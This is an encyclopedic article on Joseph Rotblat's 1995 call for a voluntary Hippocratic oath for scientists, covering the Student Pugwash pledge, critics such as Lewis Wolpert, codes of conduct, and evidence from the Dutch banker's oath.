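# Joseph Rotblat's 1995 call for a scientists' Hippocratic oath

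## What Rotblat proposed in 1995, and why

Joseph Rotblat (1908–2005) was a Polish-born British physicist who worked on the first atomic bomb, left the project before it was finished, and spent much of the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons. In his *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech*, given in Oslo on 10 December 1995, he suggested that scientists take a voluntary ethical oath like the one doctors take. He was thinking particularly of young scientists starting their careers.

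Rotblat modelled his proposal on the Hippocratic Oath, in which ancient Greek physicians promised to honour their teachers, uphold the standards of their art, help the sick and keep patients' confidences. Many new doctors still swear a modern version.

### The bomb and the Pugwash Conferences

Rotblat trained in Warsaw under the physicist Ludwik Wertenstein and moved to Liverpool in April 1939 to work with James Chadwick. Physicists had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier, and Rotblat had already seen that it might make a bomb possible. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he recalled asking Wertenstein in August 1939 whether he should work on one. Wertenstein left the decision to Rotblat's conscience but said he would not work on one himself. Underwood's biography *Joseph Rotblat* (2009) traces the idea of a scientists' oath to Wertenstein's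 teaching.

Rotblat started work on the bomb after Germany overran Poland. He reasoned that only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using such a weapon. In January 1944 he joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led bomb programme, at its laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico.

That reasoning stopped applying within the year, as Rotblat recalled in his 1985 memoir, *Rotblat Account*. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Late in 1944 it became evident that the Germans had abandoned their own bomb project. Rotblat asked permission to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

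The scientists who stayed most often told Rotblat that they did so out of scientific curiosity, because they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all of these scientists a minority with a social conscience, and thought most scientists were content to let other people decide what to do with their work. An oath addresses that attitude fairly directly, but it does much less for someone who is afraid of losing a job.

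Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, describes the circumstances of Rotblat's departure as "far more complicated" than his memoir suggests, "but no less noble". Some papers in Rotblat's archive are also inconsistent with parts of his account, according to *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013). Neither source disputes that he left. Rotblat ends the memoir with a doubt that bears on any promise about future conduct. He was not an absolute pacifist, and he could not guarantee that he would act differently if a similar situation arose, because moral concepts "seem to get thrown overboard once military action starts".

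After the war he moved into medical physics, where he could be sure that his research would benefit people. In 1955 he was one of eleven signatories of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which warned of thermonuclear war and called on scientists to meet and discuss how to avert it. They met in July 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Rotblat's Physics Today article *The Early Days of Pugwash* reports that 22 scientists attended, from ten countries on both sides of the Cold War, and that the responsibility of scientists was one of three items on the agenda. The meetings continued as the Pugwash Conferences. Participants attend as individuals, represent no government and mostly talk in private. The Norwegian Nobel Committee divided the 1995 Peace Prize equally between Rotblat and the Conferences (*Nobel Peace Prize Citation*, 1995).

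### The appeal to fellow scientists

In the lecture, Rotblat appealed to the nuclear powers, to his fellow scientists and to citizens everywhere. He proposed the oath in his appeal to scientists, whom he held partly responsible for the arms race. He granted that governments had decided to bomb Japan and to build up huge arsenals. But he quoted Lord Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, who said that new warheads begin as proposals from laboratories and that it is the technician who is "at the heart of the arms race".

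If that is right, scientists who refuse to take part avoid complicity and also cut off the supply of new designs. *Misuse of Science* (Atiyah, Benjamin and colleagues, 2000), a Pugwash background paper that Rotblat co-wrote, goes further. It describes scientists as having had to inform governments about nuclear weapons and prod them into action, and gives Edward Teller's push for the hydrogen bomb as an example. Much of the support for this view is testimony from senior insiders, which is good evidence that scientists proposed weapons but weaker evidence that governments would not have acquired them otherwise.

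Rotblat opened the appeal by attacking two precepts, "science is neutral" and "science has nothing to do with politics". He called them remnants of an ivory tower that the Hiroshima bomb had demolished. He said scientists were pushing forward the frontiers of knowledge, often without much thought for the effect on society. He then asked, as a test question, whether any scientist should work on weapons of mass destruction.

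Rotblat turned to Hans Bethe for the answer. Bethe had directed the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos and had issued a statement for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima. Then 88, he wrote of his relief that nobody had used nuclear weapons since the Second World War, and of his horror that countries had built tens of thousands of them, a hundred times more than anyone at Los Alamos had imagined. He wrote that individual scientists could still influence events by "withholding their skills", whether or not governments agreed to stop. He asked scientists everywhere to "cease and desist" from designing, improving or making nuclear weapons, and extended the call to other potential weapons of mass destruction, including chemical and biological ones.

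Bethe's demand on his colleagues was fairly narrow. He did not ask anyone to give up work on conventional arms or on dismantling old warheads. But Rotblat said that if all scientists heeded Bethe's call, the arms race would be over, with no new warheads and no French scientists at Moruroa, the Pacific atoll where France was then testing nuclear weapons.

The word "all" is important because a laboratory can usually replace one physicist who objects. Rotblat's own departure from Los Alamos had not stopped the bomb. An oath that whole graduating classes take would be one way to turn individual refusals into a collective one, though Rotblat did not explicitly make that connection.

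Rotblat then widened the subject from weapons to any research that might harm society. Governments and companies sometimes conceal the purpose of research and mislead the public about it, and he thought scientists had a duty to expose them. He said whistleblowing should become part of the scientist's ethos. He acknowledged that whistleblowers could suffer for it, giving the example of Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who had revealed that Israel's Dimona plant was producing plutonium for nuclear weapons. Vanunu received an 18-year prison sentence and spent most of it in solitary confinement. In 1995 Rotblat described reprisals simply as "a price to be paid for one's convictions". Eight years later, in *Science and Human Values*, he asked for legislation to give whistleblowers immunity.

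Rotblat then turned to the oath, which he proposed in two sentences. He said the time had come to formulate ethical guidelines for scientists, "perhaps in the form of a voluntary Hippocratic Oath", and that this would be particularly valuable to people starting a scientific career. In a third sentence, he welcomed that Student Pugwash USA, an American student organisation, had taken up the idea.

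Rotblat worded his proposal very tentatively. He called for guidelines, which he said might take the form of an oath. He offered no text for the oath and did not say who would administer it or what should happen to someone who broke it.

### The fuller case of 1999

Rotblat returned to the idea in December 1997, when he called for scientists to sign an oath and for an international panel on ethics at a meeting at the Royal Society in London, according to the Physics World report *Nobel Prize winner calls for ethics oath* (1997). He campaigned for it mainly in 1999, with a speech to the World Conference on Science in Budapest that summer, an editorial in the journal *Science* on 19 November and a long essay in *Physics World* in December.

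In *The social conscience of scientists*, Rotblat (1999) challenged the strongest version of the neutrality argument. Its defenders separate pure science from applied science. They argue that only applications can do harm, so a pure scientist's sole duty is to publish, and what the public does with the results is the public's business. Rotblat replied that this view may have been tenable when decades passed between a discovery and its use, and when other people, mostly engineers, developed the applications. By the time he wrote, an application could follow at once, often from the same people, and universities were encouraging their scientists to do applied work to bring in money. He considered it immoral for a scientist to still hold this view, because it "eschews personal responsibility for the likely consequences of one's actions".

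Fission fits this account well. It was discovered less than seven years before the bombing of Hiroshima, and Rotblat was among the physicists who worked on both the basic science and the bomb. It is harder to say how far scientists can foresee the uses of less obvious discoveries, and critics soon pressed him on this.

Rotblat then compared scientists with doctors. He argued that doctors take an oath because they have power over patients' lives, and it is essential that they use it responsibly and put the patient first. Scientists had now acquired "a somewhat similar role in relation to humanity", he said, so they needed an oath too. The parallel is strongest on power, and for scientists whose work could plausibly cause a catastrophe. It is weaker elsewhere, because scientists don't answer to anyone like a patient, a particular person who can complain about bad treatment.

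Rotblat also had a more defensive reason for proposing the oath. In *Science and Humanity in the 21st Century* (Rotblat 1999), he argued that the natural sciences had advanced faster than the social sciences, so people had learned how to destroy civilisation before they had learned how to live without war. He would have preferred to speed up the social sciences until war became unthinkable, but that could take a long time. Meanwhile, he thought, some research needed restraint, even if science temporarily lost its "completely free run". Governments could impose restraint by withholding money or passing regulations that harmed science, and Rotblat thought it far better for scientists to adopt their own code first.

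Rotblat conceded that a pledge would hardly be binding, according to Times Higher Education's *Rotblat pushes for an ethics oath* (1999), but he hoped it would put ethics high on the agenda and make future scientists think hard before committing themselves to harmful research. In the *Physics World* essay, he wrote that an oath would "at the least" have symbolic value and might also raise awareness among the young.

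Yet in the same essay he endorsed the Student Pugwash pledge and remarked that taking it would be incompatible with a career related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which would make the pledge much more than symbolic. The two claims are consistent only if people hold themselves to their promises, since nobody else would. Rotblat offered no evidence that they do. The best field evidence comes from a much later oath, for Dutch bankers.

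Rotblat expected the oath to need support from other measures. He wanted universities to teach courses on the ethical aspects of science, which he treated as a precondition for a graduation pledge. He wanted national academies of sciences to include ethical issues in their terms of reference, so that senior scientists would carry the same responsibility as new graduates. He also wanted the academies to set up ethical committees, another idea he borrowed from medicine, where in many countries a hospital committee must approve any research involving patients. Eminent scientists from several disciplines would examine research proposals for harmful long-term effects, alongside the usual reviews of merit and cost. They would begin with genetic engineering and apply the same criteria in every country.

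A committee on the hospital model could stop a project before it began, which no oath can do. The committees were therefore the part of his proposal with real power, although the oath gave the *Science* editorial its title and drew most of the attention. In 2003 Rotblat went a little further and suggested that science should perhaps have something like the General Medical Council, which can withdraw a British doctor's licence. He was concerned specifically with scientists who published alarming results on poor evidence, and did not propose taking away the licence of a scientist who broke an oath.

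The Budapest conference adopted part of this programme. UNESCO's *Declaration on Science and the Use of Scientific Knowledge* (1999) calls for a code of ethics for the scientific professions and for ethics teaching in science courses, but not for an oath.

### Earlier oaths

The idea long predated 1995. Francis Bacon imagined a similar oath in *New Atlantis* (1627), in which scientists swear to conceal the inventions they think should be kept secret. Frederick Soddy, a pioneer of radioactivity research, publicly called for a scientists' Hippocratic oath in the mid-twentieth century (Smith, 2007, *Hippocratic oath for scientists?*). Bertolt Brecht included one in the 1955 version of his play *Life of Galileo*.

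The philosopher Karl Popper developed the idea more carefully in a 1968 talk in Vienna, published as Popper (1971), *The moral responsibility of the scientist*. He observed that the original Greek oath was for apprentices and proposed one for science students with three parts: a duty to further the growth of knowledge, a duty of respect and loyalty towards teachers and colleagues, and an overriding loyalty to humanity.

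The Institute for Social Inventions, a London group, circulated an oath for scientists, engineers and executives in 1987. Signatories vowed not to let nationality, politics, prejudice or material advancement come between their work and their duty "to present and future generations". The first 19 included three Nobel laureates, according to The Scientist's *Scientists Urged to Sign Ethics Oath*.

The Institute for Social Inventions wrote that probably the most important issue was what happens to scientists who keep the oath, make a stand and lose their jobs. Robert Jungk and colleagues in Austria had considered an insurance scheme to pay such people "conscience money", but it was too expensive. Instead, they set up a fund for alternative research institutes that could employ these "refugee" scientists.

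The Buenos Aires Oath of 1988 grew out of a conference on scientists, disarmament and peace, where the Argentine astrophysicist Guillermo Lemarchand was its main advocate. Science for Peace's *An Oath for Scientists?* reproduces the text. It commits scientists never to use their abilities merely for pay or prestige, or only because an employer or political leader tells them to. They must believe, from what they know and after weighing the likely consequences, that the research serves society and peace. Lemarchand's conference paper also reviewed earlier attempts to get an oath adopted, including one at Pugwash, Rotblat's own organisation, so the idea had been circulating there for years.

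Rotblat brought the oath a Nobel lecture's audience and the standing of someone who had given up weapons work when his reason for doing it disappeared. The oath itself, the idea of giving it to students, and the loyalty to humanity did not originate with him. By 1999 he had also added courses, academies and review committees to his proposal, so it no longer relied on the oath alone to keep science out of trouble. He never wrote his own text for the oath and used the students' version when he needed one.

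## The Student Pugwash pledge and the objections to it

The pledge that Rotblat endorsed is four sentences long. Signers first promise to work for a better world in which people use science and technology "in socially responsible ways", an aim so broad that it would be hard to show anyone had broken the promise. They then promise not to use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings or ...", which is the pledge's only prohibition. Because this promise covers their education and not just their research, it would still apply to a chemist who left the laboratory for a job in government.

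Signers then promise to consider the ethical implications of their work before they act, throughout their careers. Someone could keep that promise by considering those implications and then going ahead anyway. In the last sentence, signers acknowledge that the demands on them may be great and say they are signing because individual responsibility is "the first step on the path to peace".

The pledge contains no duty to expose or resist other people's harmful work, although Rotblat had called for whistleblowing in his lecture. In 2003 he quoted the pledge alongside a European Physical Society oath that does include such a duty. Scientists who take that oath promise that if they later find others using their work to the detriment of the human race, they will try to stop it.

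The Graduation Pledge Alliance, another American campaign, focuses on the choice of employer. Its signers promise to take account of the social and environmental consequences of any job they consider, and to try to improve the organisations they work for, according to UC Davis' *Some Pledges for Scientists and Engineers*. New graduates often find it easier to turn down a job than to leave one later, so graduation is a sensible time to ask for a commitment.

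### Who wrote it and how many people signed

In his Nobel lecture in December 1995, Rotblat said that American students had already taken up the idea of an oath, so they were working on it by then. University of Michigan Student Pugwash's *The Student Pugwash Pledge* (2001) gives some support to the view that students wrote the pledge after his 1995 call, since it describes the pledge as based on ideas that Rotblat had published. When Rotblat called for an oath at the Royal Society in 1997, Jack Boag of the Institute of Cancer Research pointed out that one already existed and that Student Pugwash USA was promoting it, Physics World reported.

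The Pugwash groups' accounts give no launch date for the pledge and name no individual author. British Pugwash's *The Student / Young Pugwash Oath* credits the founders of Student/Young Pugwash. If that means the American founders, the text could date from as early as 1979, when Jeff Leifer and fellow students at the University of California, San Diego started the organisation. However, International Student/Young Pugwash's *History of ISYP* covers those years without mentioning a pledge, and Student Pugwash USA dates the signatures to the 1990s and 2000s. American students most likely wrote the pledge in the first half of the 1990s. They may well have drawn on Rotblat's ideas, since he had been active in Pugwash for decades.

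Rotblat said in 2001 that "thousands" had signed the pledge, according to Farrar (2001), in *Science body snubs 'impractical' ethics oath*, and in 2003 he added that they came from several countries. Student Pugwash USA's *The Pugwash Pledge* gives the same figure for the 1990s and 2000s together. Neither gives an exact count. Even if the figure is right, signers were a small minority of science graduates in those years, and many of those who volunteered were probably already unwilling to design weapons. Rotblat wanted whole classes to take the pledge when they graduated. In 2001 he said there were moves to include it in degree ceremonies, but two years later he was still asking for action to persuade universities.

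### Three readings of "intended to harm"

Rotblat held that nobody could take the pledge and then have a career related to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Lewis Wolpert, a developmental biologist at University College London and one of Rotblat's main critics, read it much more broadly, as barring any scientist who signed from ever working for the army or in the defence industry. Student Pugwash USA now lets signers decide for themselves what the ethical approach they promise to take means.

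The disagreement depends on what "purpose" means, which could be the signer's own aim, the employer's aim, or the function of the thing the signer helps to make. An engineer who works on a nuclear warhead to deter an attack does not aim to harm anyone, and the government that pays for it may sincerely have the same aim. So Rotblat's reading works only if a weapon's purpose is its function, which is to kill people. But a rifle has the same function, and the pledge does not distinguish weapons of mass destruction from other arms. If function is the test, Wolpert is mostly right about the defence industry, though he overstates his case, because armies also employ scientists to develop vaccines and body armour.

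Rotblat started work on the bomb to deter Hitler from using one. If "purpose" in the pledge means the signer's aim, he could have taken the pledge and still gone to Los Alamos in January 1944. He would have had to leave when his reason disappeared at the end of that year, as he did. His colleagues who thought the bomb would save American lives could have taken the same pledge and stayed.

If "purpose" means function, the pledge would have kept Rotblat out of the project from the start. His 1999 interpretation therefore rules out a choice he had made for reasons of conscience. The promise to consider the ethics beforehand would have added very little in his case, because he had already worried about the question and consulted Wertenstein.

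### A pledge that names the forbidden work

In February 2001 four American organisations launched a pledge that avoids most of this ambiguity. Roberts (2001), in *Scientists urged to renounce arms work*, describes them as three anti-nuclear groups and a national environmental organisation. They launched it in San Francisco at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large general scientific society that was also debating an oath there.

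The text appears in the Los Alamos Study Group's *Pledge to Renounce Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Signers promise never to take part in any stage of work on nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or their delivery systems, from design and testing through production and maintenance to targeting and use. They also give up any research that they have "reason to believe" others will use for those purposes.

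The signer's motive makes no difference here, so someone who wanted only to deter Hitler could not have signed and gone to Los Alamos. The word "maintenance" also makes the pledge broader than Hans Bethe's appeal, because it excludes people who only keep existing warheads in working order.

Rotblat's reading of the student pledge depends on treating weapons of mass destruction differently from weapons such as rifles. The Los Alamos Study Group and its partners also gave reasons for doing so. They wrote that weapons of mass destruction cannot reliably discriminate between combatants and civilians, or between countries at war and neutral ones, and that they can harm generations far into the future.

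Rotblat supported this pledge too. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, recorded his statement that the time had come for scientists to renounce such work. Andreas Toupadakis, who had worked at the two main American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, also supported the pledge.

Signers can tell fairly easily whether they are keeping this promise, and so can anyone who knows what their job involves. There are still some hard cases, such as an aerospace engineer whose rocket could carry either a satellite or a warhead. Most scientists would give up nothing by signing, but the tens of thousands of Americans who, by the campaigners' estimate, worked on nuclear weapon systems would have had to change jobs. The pledge also leaves out conventional arms, pollution and most of genetic engineering, all of which the students' broader wording could cover.

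### Wolpert's objections

Wolpert argued against Rotblat's oath in an essay for the Nobel Prize website. He agreed that the pledge's aims were noble and that every citizen should share them. But he argued that reliable scientific knowledge is morally neutral, and that ethical issues arise only when someone applies it to make a product, such as a genetically modified food. On this view, if genes partly determine our behaviour, that is simply a fact about the world. He held that scientists have the same duties as other citizens to be honest and do no harm, plus a duty to make their work and its possible applications public.

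A person can accept Wolpert's argument and still sign the pledge. Signers promise not to use their education for harmful purposes, and Wolpert agreed that ethics matters when knowledge is applied, as it is in designing a warhead. His argument is a stronger objection to Rotblat's proposed ethical committees, because he considered it unacceptable to censor any attempt to understand nature.

He also argued that nobody can predict what scientists will discover or how others will apply it. His example was cloning. In the 1960s biologists wanted to know whether a frog embryo's genes were lost or permanently switched off as it developed. They removed the nucleus from an egg and replaced it with one from an older cell, in some cases an adult cell. Some of these eggs developed, which showed that the genes still worked. Each resulting frog was a clone of the animal that had supplied its nucleus, but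 this was incidental to the experiment.

Several professors at McGill University made similar points when the university's newspaper asked them about Rotblat's campaign. In McGill Reporter's *At issue* (2000), the atmospheric scientist Lawrence Mysak observed that harmless research in nuclear physics had led to the bomb, while wartime work on radar had made navigation safer. Even fallout from hydrogen bomb tests had been useful, because oceanographers had used its tritium to detect deep currents.

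These examples are an argument against an oath that would hold scientists responsible for every consequence of their work, but the students' pledge forbids only purposes intended to harm, so the frog biologists would not have broken it. Wolpert's own alternative also requires some foresight, because scientists cannot publicise the possible applications of their work without trying to predict them. The European Physical Society's oath deals with discoveries that turn out badly later in a workable way, because the duty to act begins when the scientist learns of the harm.

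The Los Alamos Study Group and its partners addressed the problem of foresight more directly. They accepted that in most science the likely benefits outweigh the lack of perfect foresight, but argued that this is not true of weapons of mass destruction, so scientists in relevant fields should investigate where their work might lead. That seems right for a physicist under contract to a weapons laboratory, but it is harder to apply to a biologist whose results might interest a weapons programme twenty years later.

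Wolpert also objected to scientists, or any other experts, making ethical decisions on their own that affect everyone's lives, because the public may not share their ethical beliefs. He thought elected representatives should decide how scientific knowledge is used. He added that scientists rarely have much power over applications, since industry and government have the money.

A scientist who refuses a job does not make a decision for the public. The government can still hire someone else, and democracies have often allowed people to refuse even military service on grounds of conscience. But Rotblat hoped that *all* scientists would refuse, which would amount to a veto over government policy. So Wolpert's objection, though weak against a pledge that only a few people sign, is much stronger against one that succeeds.

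Elected representatives also need to know what is happening in the laboratories. At the Royal Society meeting in 1997, the astronomer Martin Rees said that a lack of public controls on weapons laboratories had created billion-dollar programmes with little accountability. His example was the X-ray laser, whose failure would never have become known if scientists had not told the US Congress, according to Physics World. This is a good argument for whistleblowing, which the student pledge doesn't mention.

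Finally, Wolpert asked his readers to imagine that Western scientists had refused to build the atomic bomb, and that Germany had then built one and won the war. He asked whether anyone would have praised the scientists for their "lofty, moral position". Rotblat had found much the same argument convincing when he started work on the bomb. One reply is that the argument is a better reason for starting the work than for continuing it, because work at Los Alamos continued after Germany had abandoned its project, which it had done by late 1944. Rotblat could not have known in 1939 how the German project would end.

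Another reply is that an oath should bind scientists in every country, but nobody could check whether they were keeping it, and scientists under a dictatorship are the least free to refuse. A signer could also escape the objection by judging the pledge by his or her own aims, which would permit work on a deterrent, but the pledge would then no longer exclude careers in nuclear weapons. It is very difficult for the pledge to exclude those careers and still escape the objection, which is probably the most serious of Wolpert's.

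### The AAAS debate and the memory of loyalty oaths

The AAAS examined the idea of an oath in 2000 and 2001. It found sixteen oaths for scientists or engineers from the twentieth century, most from after 1970. At a meeting in 2000, participants worried that an oath would make scientists look good without changing what they did, that some would refuse to swear any oath on principle, and that others could use one to suppress research. They broadly agreed to be tolerant of people developing oaths, but concluded that an oath posed "very serious risks for the scientific community".

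Irving Lerch, director of international scientific affairs at the American Physical Society, explained some of those risks at the San Francisco meeting in February 2001. He pointed out that cultures and religions disagree about what is socially or environmentally constructive, and that moral standards change over time, so any common text would need constant renegotiation. He also feared that such a text might give an "authoritarian meritocracy" power over research.

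Lerch reminded his audience that the last American experiment with oaths for scholars, in the 1950s, was an attempt to cleanse universities of socialism and had disastrous results. Many academics at the time had to swear that they were not communists, and some lost their jobs for refusing.

Disagreement between cultures is a problem for a phrase like "socially responsible". It is less of a problem for biological and chemical weapons, which most countries have agreed by treaty to ban. Nuclear weapons are in between, since several governments consider their own arsenals legitimate.

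Governments and universities imposed loyalty oaths, whereas Rotblat wanted a voluntary oath. In practice, the difference can be small. In 1970 Charles Schwartz, a physicist at Berkeley, required the students in one of his classes to affirm that science should enhance life and not harm people. The chancellor formally reprimanded him, according to UC Davis. Rotblat did not propose anything like that, but a student at a degree ceremony would feel some pressure to take a pledge if everyone else was taking it. Organisers could reduce that pressure by asking for signatures privately, though the ceremony would lose some of its public force.

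Agreement on a text also looked unlikely. Vivian Weil, who directed a centre for professional ethics at the Illinois Institute of Technology, told the San Francisco meeting that she had collected 101 existing or proposed codes of ethics from groups of scientists and engineers around the world. Peter Blair, executive director of the research society Sigma Xi, doubted that one oath could apply widely, but thought the discussions leading towards an oath might matter more than the oath itself.

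Farrar reported that the AAAS's committee on scientific freedom and responsibility had concluded that an oath was neither practical nor useful. Its new chairman, Lester Crawford, said they would drop the idea because scientists showed "such tepid interest" in it. Rotblat admitted that this was a blow, but he took heart from the support of young scientists. He argued that a pledge was becoming more important because cloning and genetically modified food were making the impact of science much more direct.

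Crawford's remark is decent evidence that it would have been hard to persuade scientists to take an oath. It is much weaker evidence about whether an oath would have changed the behaviour of those who took it, which needs to be tested by experiment.

### Codes of conduct as an alternative

Many critics of an oath preferred a code of conduct, a written set of rules that applies to everyone in a profession. In *Formulating International Ethical Guidelines for Science (ICSU-SCRES)*, the ethics committee of the International Council for Science gave a philosophical reason for putting codes first. It argued that people who swear an oath appeal to a principle that should hold for anyone in their position, so the principle belongs in a code, and swearing to follow it in a ceremony is optional. The committee also noted a worry that oaths could make ethics seem optional, because an oath applies only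 to the people who swear it.

The debate resumed in Britain in 2001. The biologist John Sulston, later a Nobel laureate, suggested a professional code as a kind of Hippocratic oath, partly to protect scientists from employers who might prefer them to be "economical with the truth". Ray Spier, a professor of science and engineering ethics at the University of Surrey who was preparing a 20-point code, replied that "oaths are not the way ahead".

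David King, the British government's chief scientific adviser, presented the best-known British code, the *Universal Ethical Code for Scientists*, at a science festival in York in 2007. Work on it had begun two years earlier, after a meeting of science ministers and advisers from the G8 countries. Newspapers widely reported it as a Hippocratic oath, although it did not require scientists to swear anything. Its seven principles come under the headings of rigour, respect and responsibility. Scientists should keep their skills up to date, declare conflicts of interest, prevent misconduct and avoid misleading people about scientific matters. They should also ensure that their work is "lawful and justified", and minimise and justify any harm it may do to people, animals or the environment.

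King was responding in part to a loss of public confidence after research frauds, including that of the South Korean cloning scientist Hwang Woo-suk. This is probably why so much of the code concerns honesty, which the student pledge leaves out entirely. The code is much weaker on weapons. It covers every scientist partly because it requires so little on the questions that divide them. A physicist at a government nuclear weapons laboratory, for example, is doing lawful work and could probably justify it as deterrence.

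King's code also sets no penalty for breaking its principles, so it was no easier to enforce than the students' pledge. The Royal Society thought the code would help whistleblowers, who could point to it when an employer objected. Supporters of an oath can reply that a code is easy to ignore, while someone who makes a personal promise at least has to read it. Rotblat saw no conflict between a code and an oath, and in 2003 he wanted an ethical code in the form of an oath.

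### The revived pledge

Student Pugwash USA relaunched its pledge in October 2021, according to its newsletter that month. The new version takes much more effort than signing the original did. People at any stage of their careers can sign up. They begin with 8 to 10 hours of study on ethical theory and the Pugwash approach, adding their own choices to the reading list. They then submit an essay of 1,000 to 2,000 words, or a comparable project in another medium, on how they will apply what they have learned. They can also meet other participants and mentors online.

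Participants receive a sample text, which they may adapt to their field, and submit a signed copy of their version. Student Pugwash USA then judges the quality of the commitment. It awards honours to the best submissions, allows people with satisfactory ones to take the pledge and list it on a CV, and returns the rest for revision.

This answers some of the critics, because people don't have to agree on a common text, and someone who has spent ten hours on a promise has probably thought about it. But the organisation doesn't dictate anyone's conclusions, so a weapons engineer who wrote a thoughtful essay defending deterrence could apparently take the pledge, even though Rotblat had said that such a career was incompatible with it.

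The organisers also planned to ask people about a year later whether the pledge had changed anything they did. The answers could have been useful evidence, although self-reported by volunteers. Student Pugwash USA gives no results from this follow-up and doesn't say how many people have completed the new pledge. Its latest news items date from February 2022, so the programme is probably dormant. The British version is still online, with nearly the original wording and no course or essay, and the counter on British Pugwash's page shows 53 signatures.

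## The Dutch banker's oath and the evidence on whether oaths work

Rotblat and Student Pugwash USA could not make anyone take an oath, or punish anyone who broke one. In the Netherlands, the law has required bank staff since 2015 to swear an oath modelled on the doctors' oath, and has required banks to place their staff under an outside body that can punish those who break it. Economists have also tested the oath on working bankers, who did not know they were being studied.

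### An oath required by law

The oath was a response to the 2008 financial crisis. A committee on the future of Dutch banks recommended that bank managers sign a moral statement, and in April 2012 the finance minister proposed an oath for everyone who worked at a bank, as Loonen and Rutgers recount in *Swearing to be a Good Banker* (2016). The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, strongly criticized the proposal, so the law that took effect in January 2013 covered only senior people, such as board members. Two years later the government extended the oath to all bank staff, against the Council's advice. Jeroen Dijsselbloem, the finance minister at the time, admitted that he did not know whether it would work.

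Dutch bankers make eight promises. They promise to do their job ethically and with care, and to weigh the interests of customers, shareholders, employees and society, with the customer's interests at the centre. They promise to obey the laws and codes that apply to them, keep confidences and not abuse their knowledge. They also promise to act openly and accountably, and to try to maintain trust in the financial sector. Some of these promises are as vague as the student pledge, but the promise to keep confidences is fairly easy to check.

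Loonen and Rutgers surveyed financial advisers and consumers in March 2014, before the oath applied to all staff. Neither group had much faith in it, and bank employees were particularly opposed. They recruited respondents through a financial newspaper, a financial news website and two professional bodies, so the respondents may not have been typical.

### Whom the disciplinary system punished

The banks' trade association, the NVB, made a foundation called Stichting Tuchtrecht Banken responsible for enforcing the oath. Anyone could report a bank employee to the foundation. Its director investigated and could drop the case, offer a settlement or bring a complaint before a disciplinary committee. The NVB lists the possible penalties as compulsory training, a reprimand, a fine of up to €25,000 and a temporary ban from working in banking. The first person punished was a loan officer who had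 looked up customers' information without a business reason. She received a six-month suspension in December 2016, according to NL Times' *Loan officer suspended as first Banker's Oath violator* (2016).

Herregodts, Winter and colleagues reviewed the disciplinary system for the foundation in *Evaluatie tuchtrecht bankmedewerkers* (2024). They counted 1,296 reports up to the end of 2023, in a workforce of about 69,000, and 214 rulings by the committee. More than a third of the rulings came from a single affair, in which 76 employees had copied customers' signatures. Most complaints concerned obvious misconduct, which usually broke the bank's own rules as well. The committee heard hardly any cases about how to weigh a customer's interests against the bank's, and it never settled what putting the customer at the centre means.

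Banks had made 95% of the reports that led to a complaint before the committee. A bank has good reason to report an employee who snoops on customers or forges a signature, but much less reason to report one who sells customers a poor product at its request. A similar body for scientists would have the same weakness if it depended on reports from employers, since a weapons laboratory would not report a physicist for designing weapons.

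The committee's chair criticised its limited means of judging breaches of the oath, which led to parliamentary questions (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2022). Herregodts and colleagues advised against leaving the system as it was and set out three options: repair it, redirect it towards difficult conflicts of interest, or abolish it. They doubted that the system suited banking, because bank employees have varied training and jobs, have limited freedom to depart from internal rules, and often decide in groups.

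On 25 September 2026 the foundation announced it was stopping. It accused the banks of frustrating every improvement to the system (Nieuws.nl, *Stichting achter tuchtrecht voor banken stopt*, 2026). The NVB replied that banks could develop the disciplinary rules themselves (Nieuws.nl, *Banken kunnen tuchtrecht zelf ontwikkelen, vindt NVB*, 2026). The finance ministry will not set up an independent replacement (Nieuws.nl, *Heinen komt niet met eigen alternatief voor tuchtrecht banken*, 2026). But the law described by Herregodts and colleagues requires banks to use an independent outside body, so they cannot judge their own staff unless parliament changes the law.

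The campaign group Human Rights in Finance (HRIF.EU) wants to abolish the disciplinary system and release ordinary employees from the oath. Its *Het bancaire tuchtrecht kan opgeheven* (2026) argues that the original aim was to examine the moral decisions of top bankers, and that the government lost sight of this when it made everyone take the oath.

Australia tried a voluntary oath, closer to what Rotblat had in mind. Its signers promise to "speak out against wrongdoing and support others who do the same". The Ethics Centre's *The Banking + Financial Services Oath* reports 6,349 signatories. The New Daily's *The bankers' oath that can't be enforced* (2019) reported that the oath had no enforcement mechanism and that nobody had yet faced a penalty for breaking it. Simon Longstaff, the ethicist who oversaw its creation, called it ineffectual. A public inquiry had just exposed widespread misconduct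 in Australian finance, but few bankers had signed the oath, so we can infer little from the scandal about those who did.

### A test in 201 bank branches

Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, tested whether a reminder of the oath changed the advice that Dutch bankers gave. Between August 2019 and March 2020 they sent 51 trained auditors to 201 branches of two large banks. Each auditor posed as a customer who wanted to buy a car for €8,000, was considering a loan for the full amount, and had €12,000 in savings with no particular plans for it.

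The loan would benefit the bank at the expense of the customer, who would pay fees and a much higher interest rate than the savings earned. A Dutch budgeting institute recommended that someone in this position keep about €3,800 in reserve, and the customer had enough savings beyond that to pay for the car. Advisers earned no commission on loans, but selling them could still help them meet performance targets and get promoted.

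Weitzel and Kirchler randomly assigned the branches to three groups of 67. In the control group, the auditor only presented the problem. In the second group, the auditor first mentioned having heard about the banker's oath and asked what it was for. In the third, the auditor complained that their own bank seemed to care more about profits than clients, and asked how the adviser's bank protected its clients' interests. After each visit, the auditor rated how strongly the adviser had recommended the loan and the savings, each on a scale from 0 to 6.

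Advisers favoured the loan in 46.3% of control visits, but in 29.9% of visits that began with the question about the oath. A gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. After the question about clients' interests, they favoured it in 35.8% of visits, which was not a statistically significant difference from the control group.

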